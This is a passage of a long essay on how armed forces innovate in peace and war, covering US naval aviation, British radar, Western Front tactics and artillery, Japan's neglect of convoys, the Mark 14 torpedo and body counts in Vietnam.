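The US Navy commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 1922. Admiral William Moffett, who had run its Bureau of Aeronautics since 1921, was a former battleship captain, so his fellow officers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. During the 1920s the Navy used war games to explore what carriers could do before it had many of them. Moffett kept aviators inside the Navy, where they could compete for senior posts. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for officers with aviation qualifications, which gave ambitious captains a reason to learn to fly. Ernest King, who led the Navy during the Second World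 War, earned his wings at 48.

Britain was ahead in naval aviation in 1918, but that year the government moved it into the new RAF, and the Admiralty did not regain full control of it until 1939. British naval airmen had no route to senior command in the fleet comparable to that of their American counterparts. The Royal Navy entered the war with several carriers, but they generally carried fewer and slower aircraft than American ones.

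Rosen uses the contrast to show that promotion decides whether an innovation survives. The comparison is good because both navies were at peace and had access to similar technology in the same years. But the British aircraft also belonged to another service with other priorities, so promotion was not the only difference. Outsiders also helped even in Rosen's strongest example, since Congress passed the 1926 law after a public row over air power that Mitchell had done much to start.

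About 20 years passed between Moffett's appointment and the carrier battles of 1942, which fits Rosen's account fairly well. The Navy built the carriers and trained the airmen in peacetime, but it settled how much to rely on them only during the war. Many American admirals still expected battleships to decide a war in the Pacific until December 1941, when the Japanese attacked the battleships at Pearl Harbor while the American carriers were at sea.

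British air defence developed much faster. In February 1935 scientists showed that they could detect a bomber from the radio waves it reflected. By September 1939 a chain of radar stations covered the eastern and southern approaches to Britain, and in the summer of 1940 the system guided fighters to German raids. Radar detected aircraft, and about a thousand observation posts added visual reports. People combined the information and decided which squadrons to send, so the RAF had delegated very little decision-making to machines.

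Posen gives much of the credit to the ministers who made the RAF put more money into fighters in 1937, when its leaders preferred bombers. Rosen replies that the RAF had already developed the command and warning arrangements that made radar easy to absorb. Both explanations have merit. Ministers helped decide how many fighters there were in 1940, but the fighters would have been much less useful without a way to direct them. German air raids had led Britain to build a network of observers, telephones and control rooms around London by 1918, so this peacetime success was partly an improvement on a wartime adaptation.

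The problem was also unusually clear. Grossman writes that, in Lindsay's terms, the RAF faced a "constrained" problem and met it with a centralised organisation. It knew what it had to defend and, by the late 1930s, who was likely to attack. It could also measure progress without an enemy, by flying its own aircraft towards the coast and recording the distance at which radar detected them. Sims had the same advantage, because a gunner either hits a practice target or misses it. Peacetime forces should therefore be able to improve detection, tracking and aiming within a few years if someone with authority wants them to. They can't test in the same way whether a machine would choose the right target when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

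### Why pressure can fail or do harm

Rosen thinks that major innovation is harder in wartime than in peacetime, despite these peacetime obstacles. A service at war has to work out what winning now requires, often after measuring the wrong thing, then collect new intelligence and build new units before the war is over. In his cases, which include the tank and strategic bombing, learning began early but produced results late. A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for Rosen's book says it finds that innovation is easier in peacetime than in war.

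This counts against any simple claim that wars produce new kinds of armed force. It is weaker evidence against the claim that wars speed up delegation to machines, because Rosen is writing about new branches and new ways of fighting. Adding automatic tracking to an existing gun is a much smaller job that needs engineers, money and a commander who wants it, but not a generation of officers to rise through the ranks.

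War can also shorten the wait for promotion. The US submarine force entered the Second World War with captains who had trained for cautious attacks on warships, but it needed aggressive captains to hunt merchant ships. According to Rosen, the Navy relieved commanders who did badly and promoted younger men, who proved disproportionately effective. In peacetime, the Navy would have had little evidence for choosing between commanders.

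A service can keep its peacetime habits even in wartime if the war doesn't threaten its survival. According to Greenwald's (2021) review, *Adaptation Under Fire* criticizes the US Army and Marine Corps for being slow to accept mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army also kept its own intelligence system when it could have adopted one from the software company Palantir. Meanwhile, soldiers in the field were adapting quickly.

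Pressure can also push a service into changes that make it weaker. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that this tends to happen when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service can't meet its commitments with the forces it has, so it gambles on a new capability and cuts traditional ones to fund it. When war comes, the new capability can't do the job alone, and the enemy can exploit the gaps left by the cuts.

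Kuo developed the argument in "Dangerous Changes" (2022), which uses the British Army as its main case. Between the wars the army had to police an empire and prepare for a possible war in Europe with little money. It put great faith in tanks and gave too little attention to combining them with infantry and artillery. In North Africa its armoured units repeatedly attacked without enough support, and German anti-tank guns destroyed them.

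Historians disagree about what went wrong. Searle, in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, finds that British ideas about armour were coherent and innovative until 1935. The trouble began when the army suppressed its new tank training manual and decided to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. On that reading, too much innovation hurt the army less than a reaction that stopped innovation halfway. The two accounts can overlap, since an army can commit to tanks and still let its older branches decide who gets them.

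Kuo's mechanism matters for delegation because it can operate without a war or a clever rival. When a government cuts the number of soldiers and gives them more tasks, its army has a reason to rely on machines before anyone knows whether the machines work. In peacetime, the army may not find out for years.

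## How armies learned on the Western Front, 1914 to 1918

Officers in the armies that went to war in August 1914 knew that firepower was growing and had studied its effects in the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, but their infantry still tended to attack without waiting for artillery support. By the end of the year the British and French faced the Germans across a line of trenches from Switzerland to the Channel. None of these armies had prepared for this kind of war, and most governments had expected a short one.

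All three armies then spent four years learning how to fight the war, against enemies who were learning too. They mostly learned how people should fight, and machines took over few decisions. But the dates show how long an army at war takes to notice a problem, find an answer and teach it to everyone else.

### Why attacks kept failing

Attackers could often reach the first enemy trench but struggled to advance further, as Lupfer (1981) explains in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, a history of German tactics. Infantry who got through soon moved beyond the range of their own guns, which couldn't follow over ground torn up by their shells. Shellfire also cut the telephone wires the attackers laid behind them, so the gunners didn't know where to aim. The defenders still had working railways and buried telephone lines behind them, so they could bring up reserves faster than the attackers. Even a few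 machine guns that survived the bombardment could stop an attack before it reached the first trench.

A failed attack had many possible causes, and commanders often blamed the wrong one. After an attack at Neuve Chapelle in March 1915, the British concluded that heavier bombardments would work better. But a long bombardment showed the Germans where the attack was coming and gave them time to move reserves there. Before the Somme offensive in July 1916, the British fired more than 1.6 million shells over about a week, but enough Germans survived in their dugouts to stop most of the attack.

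### From report to retraining

The German response to the Somme is the clearest example of an army turning experience into a new method. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, insisted on holding the front trench and dismissed some commanders who failed to retake it. His orders packed men where British guns could reach them most easily. Front-line units began to scatter into shell holes instead and wrote down what worked.

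*Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (Robert Foley, Defence-in-Depth, 2015) describes how German units' reports on the lessons of combat spread. In January 1916 the high command had forbidden units to exchange such reports without its approval, but the Battle of the Somme made the rule impossible to enforce. At the height of the battle a division lasted two weeks at most, and 96 divisions, about three-quarters of the German army in the west, took part over the following months. Exhausted divisions moved to quiet sectors, where neighbouring units wanted to know what to expect before their own turn came. Foley calls this horizontal innovation because units learned from one another without waiting for headquarters to collect the lessons and send them down.

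Headquarters still had to assess the reports, because they disagreed. Erich Ludendorff, who began directing the army with Paul von Hindenburg in late August 1916, toured the front and demanded accurate accounts, "not a favorable report made to order". One army group's chief of staff invited front-line officers to his headquarters after battles and questioned them about what had happened. About a dozen staff officers in the high command's western operations section compared the reports with captured French documents.

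They chose a defence in depth, and the high command issued it as doctrine on 1 December 1916. Only a few troops would hold the front. The battle zone behind them was one and a half to three kilometres deep and contained hidden machine guns and reserves ready to counterattack. Attackers would lose their artillery support and meet stronger resistance as they advanced. The commander on the spot took control of any reserves that entered his sector, even if their own commander outranked him, so he could counterattack without asking permission.

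Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, the army's leading expert on defence, thought the new doctrine made it too easy for troops to leave their trenches. Ludendorff published Lossberg's objections in an official training paper. This allowed officers to keep arguing about the doctrine but also left units with contradictory instructions.

Retraining began in February 1917 with week-long courses for divisional commanders and their staffs. Perhaps 500 to 600 officers had attended by mid-April. Many divisions had about three weeks out of the line to practise, but others had much less. One was still issuing orders based on the old tactics 12 days before the British attacked at Arras.

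The attack on 9 April went badly for the Germans, largely because the local army commander had kept his reserves too far back. Ludendorff telephoned officers who had been in the fighting, decided the doctrine was sound, and sent Lossberg to apply it. The British attacked again on 14 April, and in one corps sector their leading units lost two-thirds of their men and were back at their starting line within two and a half hours. The Germans had corrected their mistake in five days, but only because they had spent the previous seven months working out and teaching the method.

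Lupfer gives much of the credit for this to the high command, while Foley gives more to the units. Each seems to be right about a different stage. The units found the answer faster than headquarters could have, but headquarters enabled strangers to fight together using the same method. In 1917 the high command ordered units to write reports and share them widely. By June, units were complaining about the amount of paper, and the high command again restricted direct exchange between them.

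### How long the main changes took

The table gives approximate dates for five important changes.

| Change | First trials in the war | First large-scale use in battle | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| German defence in depth | July 1916 | April 1917 | 9 months |
| British platoon tactics | July 1916 | April 1917 | 9 months |
| British tanks | September 1916 | November 1917 | 14 months |
| British artillery fire without ranging shots | Autumn 1915 | November 1917 | 2 years |
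| German assault tactics | March 1915 | March 1918 | 3 years |

German assault tactics took longest, although the Germans had a working version within a year. An experimental unit of combat engineers failed in its first attack in 1915. Captain Willy Rohr took it over that August and replaced the long line of riflemen with small groups, one behind another, that carried grenades, machine guns, flamethrowers and mortars. The groups went around strongpoints and left them for the troops behind. Rohr was teaching other units by December 1915. But the German army in the west spent most of the next two years on the defensive, so it had little need to train everyone to attack. When the high command decided in November 1917 to try a decisive offensive, it wrote the doctrine in two months and was ready to attack in four.

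The British changed their infantry as fast as the Germans changed their defence. A manual of February 1917 divided each platoon of about 40 men into four sections, one each for rifles, hand grenades, rifle grenades and a light machine gun. When a German machine gun held up the platoon, some sections could keep its crew under fire while the others moved around its flank. Earlier platoons had consisted mostly of riflemen, who needed help from outside the platoon to do this.

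A British committee began work on the tank in February 1915, and the first tanks reached battle about 19 months later, on the Somme in September 1916. Fewer than 50 were available, and many broke down. At Cambrai in November 1917, almost 400 attacked together and broke through the German trenches, but the Germans counterattacked ten days later and retook about as much ground as they had lost. The Germans introduced a heavy rifle that could pierce tank armour and trained their gunners to fire directly at tanks. They built very few tanks of their own, because Ludendorff thought Germany's limited factories should make trucks.

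### Hitting guns that nobody could see

Most guns stood behind hills or woods, several kilometres from the front. To hit an enemy gun, gunners fired ranging shots while an observer reported where they landed. These shots warned the enemy that an attack was coming. To do without them, gunners had to know the exact positions of the target and their own gun, and how far the shell would drift from its predicted path.

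Surveyors solved part of the problem by fixing the position of each British battery on an accurate map with a common grid. Observers then located German guns by flash spotting. From several posts, they each took a bearing on a gun's flash, and the gun lay where the bearings crossed. Each observer pressed a key when he saw the flash, so a central post could check that they were all looking at the same one.

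Sound ranging worked in fog and against guns behind hills. The British set out a line of microphones, usually six, and connected them to a camera that recorded when the sound of a gun reached each one. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second. If it reached microphone A half a second before microphone B, the gun was 170 metres closer to A. In general,

*d*B − *d*A = *v*(*t*B − *t*A)

where *d* is the distance from the gun to a microphone, *t* is the time at which the sound arrived, and *v* is the speed of sound. All the points that fit one such difference lie on a curve, a hyperbola. Another pair of microphones gives another curve, and the gun is where the curves cross.

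The British tried the method in the autumn of 1915, but their microphones picked up the sharp crack of passing shells better than the low boom of the gun. In 1916 they introduced a microphone with a heated wire. The boom cooled the wire, changing its electrical resistance, but the crack had little effect on it.

Gunners also had to correct for wind, air pressure, temperature and the wear on each barrel. German artillery learned to do this from Captain Pulkowsky, whose method was to test-fire each gun to find its peculiarities and then use tables to correct for the day's weather. Several headquarters insisted that the method could not work, but Pulkowsky trained about 6,000 officers and sergeants in it before the offensive of March 1918. The British had used the same principle at Cambrai four months earlier.

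Sound ranging comes closest to delegation of any of these changes. Microphones and a camera took over a job that people with stopwatches had done poorly, though people still read the film, plotted the position and decided whether to fire. The German army changed its infantry tactics most thoroughly, but it was slower to give this task to a machine and mostly kept using listeners with stopwatches. The British could quickly check whether the machine worked by testing it on their own guns, whose positions they knew.

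### The Somme and Amiens

By August 1918 the British could combine all these methods. Their attack at Amiens on 8 August went very differently from the first day of the Somme.

| | Somme, 1 July 1916 | Amiens, 8 August 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire casualties | About 57,500, including 19,000 dead | About 9,000 |
| Furthest British Empire advance | About a mile, and almost nothing in the north | About 8 miles |
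| Bombardment before the day of the attack | About a week | None |
| Tanks | None | More than 400 |
| German guns located beforehand | No reliable total, but many batteries escaped | 504 out of 530 |

At Amiens the British guns opened fire as the infantry set off, and many German batteries never managed to fire back. The Germans lost about 27,000 men that day, more than half of them taken prisoner.

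The comparison exaggerates how much the British had learned. On the first day of the Somme, the French, who had more heavy guns per mile of front and more experience, took almost all their objectives, as did the British corps next to them. A better attack was therefore possible in 1916 against the same enemy. The Germans at Amiens were also much weaker than those on the Somme. They were tired, short of men, and holding ground they had captured only a few months before and had barely fortified. Fog hid the attackers, and the Canadian and Australian corps that led the attack were among the best Allied troops.

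The proportion of German guns located is the best evidence of learning, because the exhaustion of German infantry did not help British surveyors find them. The tanks were less dependable than the result suggests. Only 145 were fit for action on the second day, and only six by 12 August. Within a few days the British stopped the attack and began another elsewhere, whereas on the Somme they had kept attacking in the same area for four and a half months.

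### Why the German army learned faster

*Dying to Learn* (2023), by the political scientist Michael Hunzeker, has the best-developed explanation of the differences between the three armies. According to him, all three were looking for the same solutions: assault tactics, close cooperation between infantry, artillery and other arms, and elastic defence in depth. He concludes that only the German army developed all of them and put them into practice.

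Hunzeker's assessment, command and training (ACT) theory explains how armies learn by how they are organised. An army has to produce new ideas, identify the good ones, and get them into general use. Junior commanders produce more ideas if they have the authority to try things, but with too much authority they can ignore any change they dislike, so a moderate amount is best. To choose between ideas, an army needs trained analysts who can reach the top commander and are free to tell him that he is wrong. To spread the good ideas, one authority should control training. If every unit or school teaches its own version, the lesson gets worse each time someone passes it on, and instructors who disagree with it can keep teaching the old method.

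Filipoff's interview *Dying to Learn* compares how the armies trained. The Germans had the most centralised training before the war and centralised it further during the war. The British had traditionally let units train themselves, because small garrisons across the empire did different jobs, and they did not fully centralise training until mid-1918. The French never really centralised theirs, especially for the infantry.

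The French offensive of April 1917 shows why independent assessment matters. General Robert Nivelle had won two small victories at Verdun with a fast-moving barrage and believed he had found a formula. His headquarters welcomed optimistic predictions and ignored reports of the new German defence. Nivelle went ahead even after he learned that the Germans had captured his plan. His infantry couldn't keep up with the barrage, and German machine guns caught them in the battle zone. Many French regiments afterwards refused to attack.

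Hunzeker puts less weight on individual leaders, partly because nobody can predict which ones will back the right change. Falkenhayn, for example, backed one of the two main German changes by encouraging Rohr's assault troops, but opposed the other by forbidding the flexible defence that the Somme required.

The Western Front is about as close to a controlled experiment as a war can be, because three broadly similar armies faced the same conditions. The Defence Horizon Journal's review of *Dying to Learn* calls the choice of case "inspired" for this reason. But three armies are too few to separate three causes, especially when the German army did well on all of them. Other differences could explain some of the gap between the armies. The British had to expand from six infantry divisions in France in 1914 to about 60, and spent much of the war teaching civilians to be soldiers. The Germans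 stood on the defensive in the west for most of the war, which let them choose better ground and gave more of their troops time to train.

The ranking also depends on what counts as learning. Germany's lead shrinks or disappears if tanks and sound ranging count as much as infantry tactics. Shurkin (2018), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Learn in World War I*, argues that all three armies eventually worked out how to fight the new kind of war. He cites the historian Michel Goya, who thinks that by 1918 French infantry, artillery and aircraft cooperated closely even in small units.

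### The dispute over a British "learning curve"

In the 1990s British military historians began to describe the British army's progress from the Somme to Amiens as a "learning curve", to counter the popular belief that stupid generals had spent four years repeating the same mistake. Their case is strong, since British units were using new infantry tactics by 1917 and hitting hidden guns without warning by the end of that year.

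Critics object that a learning curve suggests steady progress by the whole army, when some divisions were far ahead of others. Paddy Griffith, whom Shurkin cites, blames much of the slowness on casualties, because units lost men so fast that too few survived to pass on what they had learned. The German system was less vulnerable to this, according to Defence-in-Depth's *Organizational Culture and Learning during the First World War* (2015), because schools and written reports kept knowledge from depending on particular people. The British relied more on personal contacts. Aimée Fox finds that the British learned in many ways, including through schools, pamphlets and informal networks, and describes the result as a mosaic, according to *Networking to Learn*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her work.

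Changes in method could also leave the British worse off. In the winter of 1917–18 they copied the German defence in depth from captured documents. They reproduced the zones, which were easy to see on a plan, but did not reorganise their command or train properly for counterattacks. On 21 March 1918 German assault troops overran much of the front in a few hours and took about 21,000 prisoners. The Germans had made better use of a captured document. In the summer of 1916 they captured a French captain's pamphlet on surprise attacks, translated it at once and gave it to their units, while the French army had circulated it only for information. Rohr had by then been teaching similar methods for at least six months, so German officers already understood the pamphlet's ideas.

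Studying how one army learned leaves out the enemy, which was adapting too. Boff (2021), in *Culture Clash*, describes the Western Front as a race between measures and countermeasures. After the Germans adopted defence in depth, the British began to make shallow attacks that stopped before they reached the main counterattack forces. The Germans put more men in the front line to resist these attacks, lost more of them to artillery, and thinned the line out again. Ground gained is therefore a poor measure of how much an army learned, since the enemy's adaptation could cancel out its improvements, and an enemy running out of men could lose ground to an army that had learned nothing.

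The Allies outlasted the Germans in men and equipment. By the summer of 1918 more than 200,000 American soldiers were arriving in France each month, and Allied industry was producing far more shells, trucks and tanks than Germany. The British would probably have needed fewer men and shells to win if they had learned faster, but better tactics alone would not have produced the victories of 1918. After the war, the British Army lost some of what it had learned.

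### The American army repeats the early mistakes

American officers had almost three years to study this fighting before the United States entered the war in April 1917. Shurkin, drawing on the historian Mark Grotelueschen, finds that visitors to the front mostly saw what they wanted to see. General John Pershing, the American commander, believed that determined riflemen could break through where the Europeans had failed. His headquarters worried that French instructors would spoil his men by teaching them trench warfare. In June 1918, US Marines attacked in lines across open wheat fields near Belleau Wood, with little artillery support, and suffered very heavy losses.

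Some American divisions then learned in weeks what the Europeans had taken years to work out. By July they were making carefully planned attacks with artillery, mortars and light machine guns, with far fewer casualties. Unlike the British and French in 1915, they had allies who had already worked out these methods and who supplied instructors and guns. Other divisions arrived later and started from the beginning. About 53,000 Americans died in the fighting, nearly half of them in the last great offensive, which began in late September.

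The American case is evidence that armies do not adapt mainly by watching other people's wars. The Americans had the reports, access to the front and allies eager to teach them, but most of their senior officers did not change their minds, whereas the army's own losses changed some minds within weeks.

### Learning fastest and losing

On 21 March 1918 the German army took about 140 square miles in a day and suffered roughly 40,000 casualties. On the Somme, the British and French had taken 98 square miles in 140 days, with more than half a million casualties. Yet the German attack did not win the war. Horses and trucks couldn't bring guns and supplies forward fast enough, hungry soldiers stopped to loot British stores, and the French moved reserves by road to close the gap.

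The new tactics also used up the troops who were best at them. Germany could equip and train only 56 of its 192 divisions in the west as attack divisions, and under the new doctrine leading units kept advancing until they were exhausted. Ludendorff launched one offensive after another until July, which left his army weaker and holding a longer front that it had not had time to fortify. The Strategy Bridge's *The Three Types of Organizational Learning* attributes much of the German defeat to this difference between levels. The army learned how to break into a trench system, but not how to turn a break-in into victory or whether it had the means to try.

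An army could measure the ground it captured every evening, but it took months to find out whether that ground was worth the men already lost taking it. Fast learning about tactics may even have made it more tempting to attack for ground that was not worth the losses, because each offensive began with an impressive success.

Germany's defeat complicates any argument that rivalry rewards whichever side adapts fastest. Germany had weaker industry and fewer allies than its enemies and was under blockade, and no infantry doctrine could make up for all of that. But Crown Prince Wilhelm, who commanded a German army group, was convinced that his side would not have survived the battles of 1917 with its old defence. If he was right, the German army had to adapt to avoid losing in 1917, even though it still lost in 1918.

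## Armed forces that failed to adapt during long wars

A long war gives a force time to correct its mistakes, but some forces have fought for years without doing so. Japan's navy left most of the country's merchant ships almost undefended for the first two years of the Pacific War. For much of that time, American submarines attacked those ships with torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode. In Vietnam, the US Army spent years judging its progress largely by counting enemy dead, without coming much closer to winning.

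In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch sorted military failures into failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt. Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war* applies their scheme to recent wars. In this scheme, a force fails to learn when it ignores the experience of earlier wars or of other forces. It fails to anticipate when it doesn't prepare for an enemy move it could have foreseen. It fails to adapt when it can't cope with what it meets during the war. Cohen and Gooch's example of all three is the French army of 1940, which collapsed in six weeks.

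This scheme identifies what a force did badly but not why. Evidence of a problem may never reach the people who could solve it, or they may misread it. Even if they read it correctly, someone else may block the solution. Some solutions also require more resources than a force thinks it can spare.

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen argues that major wartime changes come so late in large part because forces misread whether their operations are working. A force at war needs an indicator to judge this, called a measure of effectiveness. If the indicator tracks progress towards winning, officers can improve by comparing results and doing more of what works. Otherwise they get better at something that won't win the war, and more reports from the front won't help until somebody notices that the indicator is wrong and replaces it.

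### Japan's unprotected merchant ships

No major power depended on shipping more than Japan did, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947). Its factories needed imported ore, coking coal and oil, and a fifth of its food came by sea. Japan began the war with about 6.4 million tons of merchant shipping and ended with less than 1.5 million.

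| Period | Lost (million tons) | Added (million tons) | Fleet at the end (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 6.38 |
| 1942 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 5.94 |
| 1943 | 2.07 | 1.07 | 4.94 |
| 1944 | 4.12 | 1.74 | 2.56 |
| January to August 1945 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

In 1942 Japan lost 17 per cent of the merchant tonnage it had at the start of the year. It lost 35 per cent in 1943 and 83 per cent in 1944. American submarines sank about 55 per cent of the merchant tonnage lost, according to *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*.

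The standard defence against submarines was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing with warships to protect them. Japanese destroyers had helped to escort Allied convoys in European waters during the First World War, and from 1939 Japanese officers could watch Britain fighting German submarines again. But Japan's navy had won its great victories in battles between fleets, and it planned for another such battle. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II* recounts that some officers also assumed American submarines would concentrate on warships, as Japan's did. On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, the US Navy ordered its submarines to attack merchant ships.

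Japan's Naval General Staff made one officer in its Operations Division responsible for protecting shipping. Early convoys of 10 to 20 merchant ships typically had a single warship as escort. The Allies later concluded from their losses that a convoy needed three escorts plus one more for every ten merchant ships, and twice that total if it had no air cover. By that rule, a Japanese convoy of 20 ships should have had five escorts with air cover, or ten without it.

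Japan at first had only a weak warning of the threat from American submarines. They made about 350 patrols in the first 13 months, and *USN Submarine vs IJN Antisubmarine Escort* attributes their poor results largely to commanders scattering them among many kinds of mission. Faulty torpedoes must have weakened the warning further. Still, Japan's merchant fleet began to shrink in April 1942, and the navy was not seriously alarmed until late August 1943. On 15 November 1943, 23 months into the war, it set up a headquarters with overall responsibility for protecting shipping. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted only about 25 regular escorts until March 1944 and more than 150 by the end of that year, when about 60 per cent of the original merchant tonnage was gone.

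The navy also overestimated how well its defences worked. In October 1945 Captain Atsushi Oi, who had served on the escort headquarters' staff, told an American officer that the navy had estimated it was sinking 16 American submarines a month (WW2DB, *Interrogation Nav 11, Captain Atsushi Oi*, 1945). The United States lost 52 in the whole war, or a little over one a month. An officer who believed the estimate would have expected the submarine threat to shrink without any change in the navy's methods.

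Even after the navy understood the danger, other commands hindered its response. The army, the navy and the civilian ministries ran separate pools of ships, so empty vessels passed each other during a severe shipping shortage. In August 1944 the main battle fleet took control of the escort force. According to Oi, this left fewer vessels for escort work, because the fleet could now use them in its own operations. The fleet also used the escort force's patrol aircraft and lost nearly all of them off Formosa that October.

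The Diplomat's *Did a Failure to Plan for Anti-Submarine Warfare Doom the Imperial Japanese* (2019) summarises Phillip Ramirez's argument that Japan's failure in anti-submarine warfare resulted mainly from relations between civilian leaders and the armed services. Ignorance, at least of technical matters, is a less convincing explanation. *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons* reports that American investigators after the war found the Japanese high command had considered almost every advanced idea in the field, including surface radar and better depth charges, but had put few of them into use.

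Convoys also required resources that were hard to spare. In June 1942 the navy approved 40 of the 360 new frigates requested, in the same month that it lost four aircraft carriers at Midway and needed the shipyards to replace them. Convoys also use shipping inefficiently, because ships wait for one another and travel at the speed of the slowest. The voyage from Japan to Singapore took less than ten days early in the war and sometimes 24 days in late 1944. Leaving out time in port, a ship that takes 24 days delivers about 40 per cent as much cargo in a year as one that takes ten. The navy waited until it had the fewest resources to spare, although convoys would have required far less in 1942, when American submarines were fewer and the routes were shorter and more direct.

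Better convoys could have delayed the destruction of Japan's merchant fleet, and in 1942 Japan had enough ships to try them. They might still not have saved the fleet, since aircraft and mines did much of the damage in the last year of the war.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the standard torpedo of the newer American submarines, had three serious defects when the United States went to war, and each made the next one hard to detect.

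| Defect | Effect | Official remedy | Months after Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth control | Ran about 10 feet too deep | Warning to crews, August 1942 | 8 |
| Magnetic exploder | Often went off too early | Order to disable it, June 1943 | 18 |
| Contact exploder | Often failed on a direct hit | New firing pin, September 1943 | 21 |

The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo, as it had been for the guns that William Sims criticised 40 years earlier. Its own history of the affair, *Torpedoes*, is unusually frank. A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure. The bureau had moved the depth control to a part of the torpedo where it did not respond properly, and the instrument that recorded depth during tests had the same kind of error, so the records did not show that the torpedoes were running too deep. The bureau then fitted heavier warheads, which made them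 run even deeper, but kept testing with lighter practice heads.

Fleet exercises didn't expose the fault either. Crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either one, and nobody checked how far under they went. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their noses from the seabed 90 feet down, but the bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance.

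After months of complaints, Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in western Australia, ran his own test in June 1942. His crew fired a torpedo set for 10 feet through a fishing net and found the hole at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. On 1 August the bureau acknowledged that the torpedoes ran an average of 10 feet too deep, and crews could then compensate by setting them shallower.

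That exposed faults in the magnetic exploder, which was meant to sense the change in the Earth's magnetic field near a steel hull and set off the warhead under the ship, where there was no armour. In May 1926 the bureau sank an old submarine with it at the first shot, then ran no more destructive tests before the war. It also kept the device so secret that crews trained with a dummy until 1941. When torpedoes ran far too deep, the exploder was often too far from the hull to work. At the right depth it sometimes went off as much as 50 feet short of the ship, and through a periscope the explosion looked like a hit. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's analysts put the figure at no more than 2 per cent.

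Many captains had already stopped arguing and, according to NavWeaps, left port with the exploder switched on, as ordered, then disabled it once they were out of sight of land. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable it on 24 June 1943, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, though the bureau's history dates the order a month later. Submarines in the south-west Pacific, under an admiral who had helped to design torpedoes, kept using the device until the spring of 1944.

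Without the magnetic exploder, a torpedo depended on a firing pin that moved when the torpedo struck its target. The pin travelled at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a square hit could jam it against its guides. A glancing blow was more likely to work. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large tanker and then fired more torpedoes into it from a nearly perfect position. Eleven were duds, according to Zimmerman (2013). Lockwood's men found the fault by firing torpedoes at an underwater cliff and dropping dummy warheads onto steel plates, and then made a lighter pin. By January 1944, 25 months after the war began, American torpedoes were almost uniformly reliable.

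Zimmerman quotes the historian Clay Blair, who wrote that submariners found and fixed every defect against the bureau's "stubborn opposition". The bureau's history accepts much of this but shows why its officers were so confident. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, over 600 hits and only nine contact exploder failures. Some captains claimed hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, and others using the same equipment with fewer than 10 per cent. An engineer comparing those figures could reasonably have blamed the captains, so the evidence from the fleet was misleading, as was the evidence from the test range.

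Hunzeker's theory predicts trouble when analysts are not free to contradict the people whose methods they assess. In this case the bureau had approved the design, supervised the tests and ruled on the complaints. Its chief later reprimanded it for not running realistic tests in peacetime or early in the war, and ordered that no torpedo device enter service again without such a test.

The Navy relieved submarine captains for poor results, but faulty torpedoes must have caused some of those results, so it may have removed capable captains along with cautious ones.

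The number of Japanese ships that survived because of the defects is hard to estimate. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey gives an average of 77 submarine attacks a month in the first half of 1943 and 115 in the first half of 1944, while the tonnage sunk more than doubled. The average attack therefore sank at least a third more tonnage. Better torpedoes must explain part of the increase, but crews also had better radar and more experience by then.

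### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The torpedo crews knew what counted as success. The US Army in Vietnam had far more data about its operations but found it much harder to tell whether they were working.

American combat units arrived in South Vietnam in 1965, and by 1968 more than half a million U.S. troops were there. General William Westmoreland, who commanded them until 1968, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the southern guerrillas could replace them. The Army called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". The number of enemy dead, or body count, was a sensible measure for that plan if the counts were accurate and the enemy couldn't control its losses.

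The US Army's counts of enemy dead in Vietnam were unreliable. Commanders' reputations depended on high counts, and units could easily record dead civilians as guerrillas. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,889 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent said that units had often inflated the count.

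Pentagon analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could reduce its losses by fighting less often. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men also reached military age each year. Even with accurate counts, an American battalion could get better at finding and killing enemy soldiers every month without bringing the war any closer to the crossover point, where enemy losses would exceed replacements.

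The Army also made it hard for officers to learn from experience. Soldiers normally served for a year, and many officers commanded a unit for only six months, so a commander often left just as he was beginning to understand his district.

The best-known criticism of the US Army's conduct in Vietnam is *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) by Andrew Krepinevich, then a serving Army officer. He argued that the Army had built itself for a conventional war in Europe and fought the same way in Vietnam, with large units and heavy firepower, when its main job should have been protecting villagers from guerrillas. The US Marines had tried an alternative, putting squads in villages to live and fight alongside local militia. Krepinevich cites an estimate that about 167,000 troops could have done this across the country, less than a third of the American force at its peak, although General Westmoreland maintained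 that he didn't have enough men.

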